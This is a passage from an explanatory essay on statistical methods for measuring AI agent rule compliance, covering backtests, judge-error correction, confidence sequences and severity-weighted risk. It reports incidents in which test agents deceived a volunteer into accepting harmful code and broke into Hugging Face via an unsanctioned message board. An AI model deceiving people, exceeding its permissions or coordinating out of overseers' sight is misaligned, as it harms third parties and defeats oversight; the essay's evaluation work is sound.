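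The same calculation distinguishes A from B. With daily counts, A's φ is about 0.1, because its two or three violations every day are more regular than chance would produce. B's φ is 72. Multiplying B's standard error by √72 raises it to 0.1%, as large as the estimated violation rate, which is about what one would expect when an estimate rests on one event.

### Two tests from banking

Bank regulators have a similar problem. A bank's *value at risk* is a loss that its own model predicts it will exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1%. Regulators check the model by counting the exceedances in about a year of trading. Under the Bank for International Settlements' published rules, up to four exceedances in 250 days put the model in the green zone, five to nine in the amber, and ten or more in the red. A multiplier in the bank's capital requirement rises from 1.5 in the green zone to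 2 in the red.

The amber zone exists because either an accurate or an inaccurate model can produce five to nine exceedances. According to BIS, an accurate model has exactly five in 6.7% of samples and five or more in about 11%.

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a formal test of the share. If the allowed share is q₀ and the observed share is q̂, the statistic is

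LR = 2 [x ln(q̂/q₀) + (n − x) ln((1 − q̂)/(1 − q₀))]

The test statistic is zero when the observed share equals q₀ and grows as the two move apart. A value above 3.84 is evidence at the 5% level that the true share differs from q₀.

A year of daily data gives this test little power. In *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, Campbell (2005) reports that with a threshold of eight exceedances, the test would detect a bank whose true rate is 3% instead of 1% only 65% of the time. That figure looks too high, since a direct calculation gives about 50% for eight or more exceedances and 64% for seven or more. Campbell's figure for two years of data is about 90%.

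Kupiec's test ignores the order of the exceedances. Campbell points out that four large losses in a row may be a worse sign than eight spread over two years. Christoffersen's test, from 1998, checks for this kind of clustering by comparing each day with the day before. Lopez (1999), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, sets out the calculation. The evaluator counts how often a good day follows a good day, a bad day follows a good day, and so on, which gives two rates:

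π₀₁ = share of good days that a bad day follows

π₁₁ = share of bad days that another bad day follows

If days are independent, the two rates should be about equal. The test statistic is twice the gain in log-likelihood from using two separate rates instead of one, and its critical value is again 3.84. Adding this statistic to Kupiec's gives a joint test with a critical value of 5.99.

An evaluator can apply both tests to A and B by treating actions or hours as the days:

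| Test | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Kupiec: share of bad actions against 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Christoffersen: consecutive actions | 0.1 | about 1,100 |
| Kupiec: share of bad hours against 1% | 208 | 8.5 |
| Christoffersen: consecutive hours | 15.8 | 0.0 |

When applied to actions, Kupiec's test can't distinguish the two systems, because each has exactly the allowed share of violations. Christoffersen's test clearly detects B's burst. Its statistic is 1,100 if the 72 violations were consecutive, and about 550 if the hour's 28 acceptable actions were spread evenly among them. Both values are far above the critical value of 3.84.

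The hourly results need more careful reading because both tests are two-sided. A fails Kupiec's test because it has too many bad hours, and B fails because it has too few. A fails Christoffersen's test because its bad hours are too regular, not because they cluster. If the hours were independent, about seven of A's bad hours would have immediately followed another bad hour, but none did. A safety evaluator should check the direction of a difference before acting on it, or use a one-sided test.

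Another problem, which Campbell notes, is that Kupiec's statistic is undefined when there are no violations, because it then contains the logarithm of zero. The usual fix is to set that term to zero, but a 250-day year with no violations then scores 5.03 and fails the test. An accurate model has such a year 8% of the time, which helps explain why the test rejected accurate models 9.5% of the time instead of 5% in Lopez's simulations.

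Christoffersen's test also compares only consecutive observations. A's violations come exactly ten hours apart, but the test shows nothing unusual when applied to individual actions. Campbell reviews a later test that uses the time between violations and is better suited to such patterns.

### When the judge makes mistakes

These calculations assume that the log marks every violation correctly. For most deployed agents, the marks come from another language model acting as a judge. Two numbers describe the judge's accuracy. *Sensitivity* is the share of true violations it flags, and *specificity* is the share of acceptable actions it leaves unflagged.

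Suppose 0.1% of actions are violations, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity. It flags

0.001 × 0.90 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 1.09%

of actions, almost eleven times the true rate. In a month of 72,000 actions, that makes about 784 flags, of which only 65 are real violations. The judge also misses seven.

A strict window rule magnifies the effect of false alarms. An hour with 100 acceptable actions has a 37% chance of avoiding a flag. With this judge, B's share of clean hours would drop from 99.86% to about 37%, and A's from 90% to about 33%, so the gap between them would shrink from about 10 percentage points to about 4.

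If the evaluator knows the judge's error rates, a formula from epidemiology, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, can correct the overall share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in one step. Let θ be the true share of violations, p the flagged share, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. Then

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

and solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

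In the example, this is (0.0109 + 0.99 − 1)/0.89, which recovers the true 0.1%.

The evaluator has to estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled actions, and when violations are rare, the corrected violation rate is very sensitive to the estimated specificity. If that estimate is 99.1% instead of 99%, the corrected rate doubles to 0.21%. If it is 98.9%, the corrected rate is negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets negative results to zero, but zero then means only that the judge's false alarms could account for every flag.

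Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a variance that includes this uncertainty:

variance of θ = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled acceptable actions and labelled violations. In one of their examples, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. An interval that wide is useful for an accuracy of 70% but not for a violation rate of 0.1%. When θ is tiny, the middle term dominates, so labels for acceptable actions matter most. With 1,000 such labels, the estimate in the example is 0.1% plus or minus 0.7 percentage points.

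People would have to label about 38,000 acceptable actions to estimate the judge's specificity to within 0.1 percentage points. If they labelled 38,000 random actions instead, they could estimate the violation rate directly to within about 0.03 percentage points, so they would not need the judge.

A judge like this is more useful as a filter. People could check all 784 flags to remove the false alarms, leaving the 65 real violations. They would then need to check a random sample of the unflagged actions for misses. If 3,000 of these contained no violation, the rule of three would put at most about 71 undetected violations among all the month's unflagged actions. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) similarly combines a judge's scores with audits. It adds the average score to the average error that auditors find. In the example, the flagged share is 1.09% and the average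 error is −0.99 points, which gives 0.1%. This works even if the judge's error rates change, as long as the auditors choose actions at random with known probabilities.

Low sensitivity is harder to notice because it makes the agent look good. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that judges of agents handling customer transactions recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In one setting, the judge flagged nothing, and no formula can recover the true rate from that. If a judge with this sensitivity flags one case in ten, the paper's illustrative correction puts the true rate between 29% and 56%. The paper gives this range only as an order of magnitude, because it measured sensitivity by pattern and flags by turn.

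The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's rate of 34 severe flags in 54,218 tasks (0.063%). With so few flags, the monitor's specificity must be at least 99.94%, but its sensitivity could still be low. If it caught a fifth of severe cases, the true rate would be about 0.3%.

A comparison of two models can also be biased if the judge's specificity differs between them. Suppose an old and a new version both break the rules in 0.1% of actions, but the judge's specificity is 99% for the old one and 98.5% for the new one, perhaps because the new one phrases things differently. If the evaluator corrects both results using the old version's specificity, the new version appears to have a violation rate of 0.66%.

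Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found errors of this kind with real models. The test compared the answers of two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from a benchmark with known answers. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Sharing one set of error rates between models can then turn a real advantage into an apparent disadvantage, with a confidence interval that excludes the truth. The error grows in proportion to 1/J.

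Lee and colleagues are more optimistic about reusing a judge's error rates. They prove that the correction still works when the mix of cases changes, provided the judge's errors depend only on whether a case is truly good or bad. Safety testers can then fill the labelled set with violations that would be rare in normal use. Fiedler shows that this condition can fail when the model changes. Checking it takes some labelled data from each model, so reusing the error rates saves less labelling.

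### Changing systems

A 99.9% claim requires 125 failure-free days, which an operator who replaces the model every two months never reaches. Sixty failure-free days, or 1,440 hours, support only a claim of about 99.8%. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence stops being valid when the model, its tools or the documents it consults change, and that operators should treat every update as a repair and measure its effect. There is little research on this. Of the 262 papers that *Beyond Component Testing* reviews, 105 deal mainly with an agent's behaviour and only 14 mainly with whether the evidence stays valid over time.

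Pooling data across versions avoids restarting the count after each update, but it can hide a bad update. If the old version ran for 2,500 hours without a violation and the new one was in violation for 10 of its 500 hours, the combined figure is 99.7%, while the figure for the new version alone is 98%.

The violation rate can also change because the mix of tasks changes, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose 90% of an agent's actions are on easy tasks, where 0.05% of actions are violations, and 10% are on hard tasks, where 0.55% are. The overall rate is 0.1%. If the share of actions on hard tasks doubles to 20%, the overall rate rises to 0.15%. An operator who reports the rate separately for easy and hard tasks can distinguish a change in the mix from a change in the agent.

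### Checking the figure continuously

Operators of a live system check its figures every day, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval is right 95% of the time only when it is checked once, at a time fixed in advance. An operator who keeps checking and stops when the result is favourable will be wrong more often. In the extreme case, the operator restarts the count after each failure until the agent completes 2,995 clean hours. An agent at exactly 99.9% has a 5% chance of passing any single attempt, but with unlimited restarts it is certain to pass eventually, after 2.2 years on average.

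A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value at once with a stated probability:

P(θ is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 1 − δ

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a simple way to build one. The evaluator divides the total error probability δ among the sample sizes, allowing δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²) for the nth. These shares add up to δ, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The interval at size n is the observed average plus or minus

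bₙ = √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n)

The evaluator can then stop at any time for any reason. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the idea to a limit on violations. Its method samples a model's answers until the whole interval lies on one side of the limit, then certifies or rejects the model.

This simple formula gives a margin that is far too wide for high targets, because it allows for the variability of a fraction near 50%, which is much greater than that of a fraction near 99.9%. At 720 windows and δ = 0.05, the margin is 11 percentage points. Shrinking it to 0.1 points would take about 19 million windows, or more than 2,000 years of hourly data.

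A running likelihood ratio is better suited to rare failures. Suppose the operator wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of windows fail and hopes the true figure is 0.01%. The score starts at 1. Each clean window multiplies it by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009, and each failed window multiplies it by 0.0001/0.001, or 0.1. The operator makes the claim when the score reaches 20. If the risk is 0.1% or more in every window, the expected score never rises above 1, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in twenty.

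Without failures, the score reaches 20 after 3,327 windows, while the fixed test needs 2,995. With hourly windows, being able to check the results at any time therefore adds about two weeks. After each failure, the operator needs about 2,560 more failure-free windows, but doesn't have to start again or decide in advance how many failures to allow.

This test doesn't require independent windows, but it assumes that future risk will be similar to past risk. An agent can build up a high score during three months of easy work and then fail on harder tasks.

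*Alignment Monitoring* (2025) applies such methods to live monitoring, keeping upper and lower bounds on a system's average score while it runs. *SIEVE* (2025), designed for checking datasets of code, publishes a "confidence card" with the number of items checked, the violations found and the current interval, so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. Its guarantee depends on drawing items at random, which is easy with a dataset but harder with a live agent, whose tasks arrive in whatever order its users choose.

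Before release, testers can also save effort by choosing carefully which questions to ask. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) does this by predicting, from earlier models' results, which questions a new model will get right. The confidence sequence stays valid even if the predictions are wrong, but it may take longer to narrow.

When the violation rate drifts, the evaluator has to decide which rate to estimate. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) allows the true rate to change at every step and puts its bounds around the average so far, which changes slowly. If an agent fails in 0.1% of windows for 10,000 hours and then in 1% for 500 hours, its running average is still only 0.14%. An operator who wants to detect a deterioration needs a method that gives less weight to older data.

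Methods that detect changes usually come with a weaker guarantee. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) monitors models that predict which borrowers will default. Each month it tests whether the model's risk scores still separate good loans from bad ones, even if defaults have become more common overall. At the 5% level, it guarantees an average of at least 20 months before a false alarm. An operator who checked an agent every hour at the same level could get a false alarm every 20 hours on average, so hourly monitoring needs a much stricter level. Limiting false alarms to about one a year would require a level of about 0.01%, which would also make the monitor slower to detect a real change.

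## Rare large failures

An evaluator can estimate the compliant fraction precisely, correct it for the judge's errors and keep it up to date, and still not know how much harm the agent did, because a pass-or-fail verdict doesn't show how severe each failure was.

### What a pass-or-fail count discards

Suppose each of A's 72 violations does one unit of harm, about as much as misfiling a document, for a monthly total of 72. If one of them had instead been the deletion of a customer's database, with a harm of 10,000, the total would be 10,071, about 140 times as much. But 99.9% of A's actions would still be compliant and 90% of its hours would still be clean. Its MCR curve and its results on Kupiec's and Christoffersen's tests wouldn't change either, because the passes and failures would be the same.

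The count can also lead an operator to fix the wrong fault. Suppose A's operator has time for only one of two repairs:

| | No repair | Prevent the 71 small violations | Prevent the large one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant actions | 99.9% | 99.9986% | 99.9014% |
| Clean hours | 90% | 99.86% | 90.14% |
| Total harm | 10,071 | 10,000 | 71 |

An operator with a target for clean hours would prevent the small violations and leave more than 99% of the harm in place.

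### The argument that the fraction tracks harm

Defenders of the fraction can reply that A's deleted database is a contrived case. If F is the share of N actions that comply, total harm is

H = N × (1 − F) × average harm per violation

As long as the average harm stays about the same, halving the share of violations halves the harm. The argument needs three premises:

1. Each violation does a small amount of harm, with a known upper limit.
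2. The harms add up, so that the total is the sum of what each violation would have done alone.
3. The operator notices failures and repairs them before they do much more damage.

The limit on harm per violation must be low as well as known. With a limit of 10,000 units, A's 72 violations could have done up to 720,000 units of harm. The limit has to come from what the agent is able to do rather than from its record, because a month without a disaster doesn't show that a disaster was impossible. One mistake can do little harm if the agent only drafts letters for a person to check, but a great deal if the agent can delete production data. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* makes a similar distinction between agents whose work a person approves and agents whose output is the final action. An operator can therefore keep the limit low by restricting permissions. Pan and colleagues recommend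 specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's but giving it no more authority than untrusted software.

The total harm from several failures often differs from the sum of their individual harms. The sum can overstate the damage, as when the same password leaks twice, which is hardly worse than leaking once. More worryingly, the sum can also understate the damage. A hundred small facts about a patient may each be harmless alone but identify the patient when combined. Pan and colleagues suggest monitoring whole sequences of actions because each step can look ordinary while the sequence departs from the authorised task. A judge that marks actions one by one could pass every step of such a sequence.

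Repairing a failure requires noticing it and being able to undo it. An operator can restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't make people forget a medical record they have read. Repair must also be quick, because an agent may repeat a fault thousands of times before anyone corrects it.

### When average behaviour is enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano states these conditions precisely in *Low stakes alignment*. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions. Only its average behaviour then matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. If the inputs change and the system behaves badly for a while, retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

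The formal definition compares the AI with an aligned system, one that does what its operators intend. Let U[t](y) be the expected value of the future if the AI produces output y at step t and is aligned from then on. Let ρ be the most that one choice of output can change this value, and let k be the number of steps before the AI can learn from what it did. Over T steps, the goal is to lose no more than

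O(ρk√T)

compared with an aligned system, where O means "up to a constant factor". The product ρk is the damage the AI can do before retraining. As T grows, the loss per step shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

To get the total loss, Christiano adds up the loss at each step:

total loss = Σ (U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]))

where y*[t] is the aligned output and y[t] the actual one. This definition makes harms add up even when several actions combine into one disaster. The early steps cost little, because an aligned system would not complete the sequence, and most of the loss falls on the step after which nobody can prevent the disaster. But that step then has a very large loss, so ρ is no longer small.

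The conditions are demanding, as a rough calculation shows. If each of A's actions is worth one unit when it goes well and the unknown constant is 1, the permitted loss ρk√T is less than the value of all T actions only when T exceeds (ρk)².

| Largest loss from one action | Time to retrain | Actions needed | Time at A's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour (100 actions) | 10,000 | 4 days |
| 1 | 1 day (2,400 actions) | 5.76 million | 6.6 years |
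| 10,000 | 1 hour (100 actions) | 1 trillion | 1.1 million years |

Average behaviour soon becomes a good guide when mistakes are small and the operator corrects them hourly, but if a single mistake can cause a loss of 10,000 units, the guarantee is useless even with hourly retraining.

The guarantee also rests on assumptions that no operator can fully meet. Mathematicians have proved the √T bound for convex (bowl-shaped) training problems, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks but offers only a heuristic argument. That argument starts by assuming a perfect measure of value, which he acknowledges is unavailable because some consequences appear only years later.

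A disaster can happen even when the stakes are small at every step. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still cause great trouble there if people didn't understand what the steps were doing. The measured compliant fraction could stay at 100% throughout, because nobody would know that a step was a violation.

### Scoring compliance and severity separately

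*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures how often agents break rules and how bad the violations are. Researchers at Princeton University tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 from τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, and ran each task five times. Another language model judged the violations.

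The compliance score is the share of tasks without a violation, so it is a compliant fraction. The harm score uses only the tasks with a violation. Each of these gets the weight of its worst violation (0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high), and the score is one minus the average weight. The two scores combine into

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm score)

The product on the right is the probability of a violation times its expected severity, a standard definition of risk. The paper leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because violations are a "tail phenomenon", meaning that the rare extremes matter most. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average score. The paper therefore treats any deterioration in safety as a breach of a hard constraint.

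The most recent models broke fewer rules, and most of their violations were of low or medium severity, but Princeton's *Key Findings* notes that severe violations persist. On τ-bench, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. The judge also checked for unauthorised changes, missing identity checks and giving in to customers who tried to get around a policy. Safety scores improved for almost every model when the team excluded tasks with grading errors, so part of the apparent violation rate came from the test itself.

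Separate scores are useful because the combined score hides differences in severity. In Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the agents in fifth and sixth place both have a compliance score of 0.96 and a safety score of 0.98. Their harm scores are 0.71 and 0.45, so the sixth-place agent's average violation was almost twice as severe. The third-place agent committed some violations, as its compliance score of 0.99 shows, but its safety score rounds to 1.00.

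The severity scale is also too narrow to reflect the harm of rare disasters, since a high-severity violation counts only four times as much as a low-severity one. If each of A's hours is a task and all its violations are low-severity, A's safety score is 0.975. Making one violation high-severity lowers the score to 0.974, although total harm rose 140-fold in the example above. The authors acknowledge that their choice of metrics is subjective.

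The task sets are small for measuring rare events. The 26 τ-bench tasks, run five times each, give 130 runs per model. Even if none of these runs had a severe violation, the true rate could still be as high as about 2% by the rule of three, or higher if runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. The team could not use more tasks from the same benchmark because it had to drop 24 of the original 50 airline tasks, which contained errors.

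### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), it ran the test 122 times across seven models and identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Two came from one run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

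| | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Compliant fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 79% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 97% |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 92% |

The 92% figure weights the ten runs equally, but most of the serious behaviour came from a single agent's sustained attempt to deceive people into accepting harmful code. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left in public. An interval that assumed 122 independent runs would therefore be too narrow.

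AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so a score based on actual damage would rate the ten runs the same as the other 112. That would be too generous, because the outcome depended partly on an alert volunteer who refused the code. AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases. It also cautions that it deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and that it can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. The 92% figure applies to this test and shouldn't be used as a forecast for the public versions of the models.

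In the other, larger incident, OpenAI agents in an internal test of hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) called it "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent hacked Hugging Face, went undetected for days*, which relays a Reuters investigation. If there were no violations during the rest of the year, 362 of 365 days would comply, or 99.2%. An agent that misfiled one document on each of three days would get the same score.

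Even this count of bad days depends on when the violation began. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked from 11 to 13 July. Counting from 8 July gives six bad days and a score of 98.4%. Activity leading up to the attack began in May, so counting every day since then could lower the score to about 80%.

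Counting agents gives a very different result. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research identified about 1,200 agents that used an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, so only 42% stayed out of it, and none had a clean record if using the board counts as a violation. Pan and colleagues decline to calculate rates from incident reports because the reports seldom include exposure. Days of the year are an easy substitute for exposure, but they don't measure how much work the agents did.

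The incidents also bear on the assumption that operators notice failures in time. AISI's agents acted between 25 and 28 July, and the institute stopped them within an hour of a security alert on the 28th. The alert came from general network monitoring because nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran. OpenAI took longer. According to Forlini, Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until the 20th. If OpenAI had calculated a compliant fraction from its own alerts on 15 July, the attack would not have lowered it.

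### Separate targets for each level of severity

An operator can calculate the fraction of time separately for each level of severity. Doctors do this for people with diabetes who wear a continuous glucose monitor. Under international consensus targets from 2019, most adults should spend more than 70% of the time with a glucose level between 70 and 180 mg/dL, less than 4% below 70, and less than 1% below 54. The limits are tighter at the low end because very low glucose can quickly cause confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. Separate limits distinguish between two people who are both in range 75% of the time when one spends the rest slightly too high and the other spends it far too low, which is much more immediately dangerous.

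As *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* describes, aviation regulators class failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic and set a lower target probability for each step up in severity. The target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours.

A's operator could set targets like these, which are invented for the example:

| Severity | Example | Most allowed | Allowed in a month | A's violations |
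|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A misfiled document | 1 in 1,000 actions | 72 | 71 |
| Serious | Private data sent to the wrong colleague | 1 in 100,000 actions | 0.72 | 0 |
| Critical | A deleted customer database | 1 in 10 million actions | 0.0072 | 1 |

A meets the targets for minor and serious violations, but its one critical violation uses up more than eleven years of the critical allowance. The single fraction of 99.9% did not show this.

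The strictest target is also the hardest to verify. By the rule of three, A would need about 30 million actions without a critical violation to demonstrate a rate below 1 in 10 million. At its present pace, that would take 35 years. Aviation faces the same problem on a larger scale, since demonstrating a rate below one failure in a billion hours would require three billion failure-free hours. Engineers in aviation and similar industries therefore rely heavily on analysing how parts can fail. This works less well for an AI agent because nobody has fully listed its parts or the ways it can fail.

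Someone also has to assign the severity levels, which requires knowing the context as well as the action. The same delete command is trivial in a test folder and critical in a live database. Scoring by actual damage rewards luck, and AISI's case shows how much that can matter. It is fairer to the people at risk to score by potential damage, but this requires judging what might have happened. Someone other than the operator should make that judgement, because an operator under pressure to meet a critical target has a reason to be lenient.

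Severity levels are also useful for choosing a response. Pan and colleagues propose responses that escalate with severity, from extra logging to human confirmation to blocking the action or isolating the system. They would evaluate these responses partly by the share of unsafe actions stopped before they have any external effect. However, the top level, critical, has no upper limit, so a count by level gives deleting one customer's database the same weight as deleting every customer's database.

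### Weighting violations by their harm

Pan and colleagues measure risk by the same product of probability and expected severity. For A, with the deleted database included, the risk per action is

0.001 × 139.9 = 0.14

compared with 0.001 when every violation did one unit of harm. Unlike the fraction, this measure does respond to the large failure, and it has no upper limit if the severity scale has none.

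The average harm per violation may depend almost entirely on one event. For A's 72 violations, the average is 139.9 and its standard error is 139. Pan and colleagues consider it common for most of an AI agent's failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic, but they give no data on how common this is.

Suppose one violation in a thousand does 10,000 units of harm and the rest do one unit each. The true average harm per violation is about 11. But a month with 72 violations has a 93% chance of containing no large one, in which case the operator reports an average of 1. In nearly all the other months, the operator reports about 140, so the monthly figure is never close to the true average. An operator who replaces the model every two months would usually see only the low figure and conclude that severity isn't a problem.

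For some patterns of harm, even a very long record doesn't help. A common model for heavy tails is the Pareto distribution, in which

P(harm > x) = x^(−α) for x of at least 1

If α is greater than 1, the average harm is α/(α − 1), which is 11 at α = 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite, and the reported average tends to keep rising as the record gets longer. Actual harm has some limit, but the average then depends mostly on that limit, which ordinary operation doesn't reveal.

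The calculated risk also depends on the severity scores the evaluator chooses. Scoring the deleted database at 1,000 units instead of 10,000 cuts A's calculated risk by about 90%. Converting harms into money makes the scores less arbitrary, though this works better for a wrong refund than for a leaked diagnosis. Publishing the severity scale and the raw list of severe violations lets readers redo the calculation with different scores.

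### Expected shortfall

Bank regulators faced the same problem with value at risk, which reveals nothing about how large the losses are on the 1% of days that exceed it. In 2016 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, published rules that replace it with *expected shortfall* when banks calculate how much capital to hold against trading losses. Expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst share of days:

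ES = average loss on the worst 2.5% of days

The committee moved from the worst 1% to the worst 2.5% at the same time. If losses follow a normal distribution, the two changes together hardly affect the figure, which goes from 2.33 to 2.34 standard deviations, but if losses are heavy-tailed, the figure can change a great deal. For a Pareto distribution, expected shortfall is three times the value at risk at the same level when α = 1.5, and eleven times when α = 1.1.

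For A and B, an evaluator can treat the harm in each hour as a loss. The worst 2.5% of 720 hours is 18 hours.

| | A, all harms 1 | A, one harm of 10,000 | B, all harms 1 | B, one harm of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean hours | 90% | 90% | 99.86% | 99.86% |
| Total harm | 72 | 10,071 | 72 | 10,071 |
| Value at risk (97.5%) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected shortfall (97.5%) | 1 | 556.5 | 4 | 559.5 |

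Neither value at risk nor the share of clean hours reflects the deleted database in either system, but expected shortfall rises sharply because of it. Expected shortfall also distinguishes A from B when all the harms are equal, because B's 72 violations fell in one hour. An evaluator who wants to limit harm can therefore cap expected shortfall instead of setting a target for clean hours.

Expected shortfall still requires a severity scale, and its value depends on the level and the window. Averaging the worst 1% of A's hours instead of the worst 2.5% raises its expected shortfall from 556.5 to about 1,390 on the same log. The average is also about the same for one hour with 10,000 units of harm as for 18 hours with about 556 each, although these need different repairs.

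Expected shortfall is also difficult to estimate. A's figure depends on one event and would have been 1 in a month without it. If α is 1 or less, expected shortfall is infinite, as is the average. Checking a forecast of expected shortfall is harder than counting exceedances of value at risk, so bank regulators still use that count to check models, even though they base the capital requirement on expected shortfall.

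### Estimating rare events from smaller samples

An operator can't wait for several disasters in order to measure how often they happen. *Extreme-value theory* offers a way to extrapolate from moderately severe events to worse ones. For many distributions, the part of a loss above a high threshold u approximately follows

P(harm > u + x, given harm > u) = (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

where β sets the scale and ξ measures how heavy the tail is. For heavy tails, ξ is positive and plays the role of 1/α in the Pareto distribution.

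Suppose an operator has a log of 1,000 violations, of which 50 did more than 10 units of harm and none did 10,000. The *Hill estimator* gives the tail exponent from these 50:

α = 50 / Σ ln(harm / 10)

If the estimate of α is 1, the chance that a violation exceeds 10,000 units is 0.05 × (10/10,000) = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000. The operator can calculate this even though no violation that large has occurred. But the standard error of α is about α/√50, or 0.14, so the 95% interval for α runs from 0.72 to 1.28. The chance of a violation above 10,000 units could be anywhere from about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 136,000.

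That range doesn't account for the largest uncertainty, which is whether severe violations are just larger versions of moderate ones. This is plausible for wrong refunds, where the same error can involve ten dollars or ten thousand. It is much less plausible for a coordinated attack on another company, which may have no smaller counterpart in the log. The method can't be used on A's log, which contains 71 harms of 1, one of 10,000 and none in between.

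Testers can also create the conditions in which severe failures are likely. Pan and colleagues describe three kinds of *accelerated testing*: running more tasks, feeding the agent faulty or hostile inputs, and disturbing its environment, for example with broken tools. The incidents suggest also giving agents tasks that may be impossible. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had such a task and a great deal of time. Of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board, 93% were among the hardest 22%. AISI also thinks that nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some of its agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

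To turn the results of such tests into a rate for normal use, the evaluator multiplies by how common the conditions are:

overall rate = Σ (share of real tasks of each type × failure rate for that type)

Suppose 0.5% of real tasks are nearly impossible, and an agent commits a severe violation on 2% of these and never on other tasks. Its overall violation rate is 0.01%. A thousand random tests would have a 90% chance of finding no violations, while a thousand tests on nearly impossible tasks would find about 20. Multiplying the 2% rate from those tests by the 0.5% share of such tasks gives the overall rate of 0.01%, and 20 violations are enough for a reasonable confidence interval.

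An estimate from accelerated testing depends on the share of nearly impossible tasks in real use, which an operator may know only roughly. If that share is 2% instead of 0.5%, the overall rate of severe violations is four times as high. The evaluator must also know in advance which conditions are dangerous. The calculation assumes that ordinary tasks carry no risk. If they actually have a severe violation once in 5,000 runs, the true rate is about three times the estimate, and a thousand random tests would probably not reveal the mistake. Accelerated testing can therefore find severe failures efficiently, but it can't show that there are no others.

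### Error budgets and violations that must never happen

A's deleted database would barely affect an error budget that counts all violations equally, because the deletion uses only 1 of 72 permitted violations, or 1.4% of the month's budget. Under a rule like the one in CASE, the agent would keep nearly all the autonomy it had just misused. Weighting violations by harm fixes this, because the deletion would then use 139 times the 72-unit budget, but the budget would still register the harm only after the customer had lost the data.

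A budget also raises a moral objection. When a web service fails, the people affected are mostly customers, who have a contract and may get a refund. The volunteer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive had not agreed to take part in a test. A budget lets the operator decide how many such violations are acceptable and lets the team treat the unused portion as room for more risk. It is hard to see how an operator could justify that to someone who bears the harm and gains nothing from the extra speed.

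Supporters of budgets can answer that "never" isn't a measurable promise. Any agent with useful permissions has some chance of a severe failure, whether or not anyone states a number. Aviation regulators state a target of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for each type of failure. In a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, a failure type that only just met this target would cause one catastrophic failure every 20 years on average.

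This answer justifies a numerical target but not a budget. Aviation engineers use the target to design an aircraft before it carries passengers. Airlines don't treat a year without a crash as permission to take more risk the next year, and investigators examine every crash even if the long-run rate is below the target. An operator of AI agents could likewise set a maximum probability of critical violations for the design, and stop the agent for an investigation whenever one occurs. This is close to the zero tolerance that *Beyond Component Testing* recommends for critical events.

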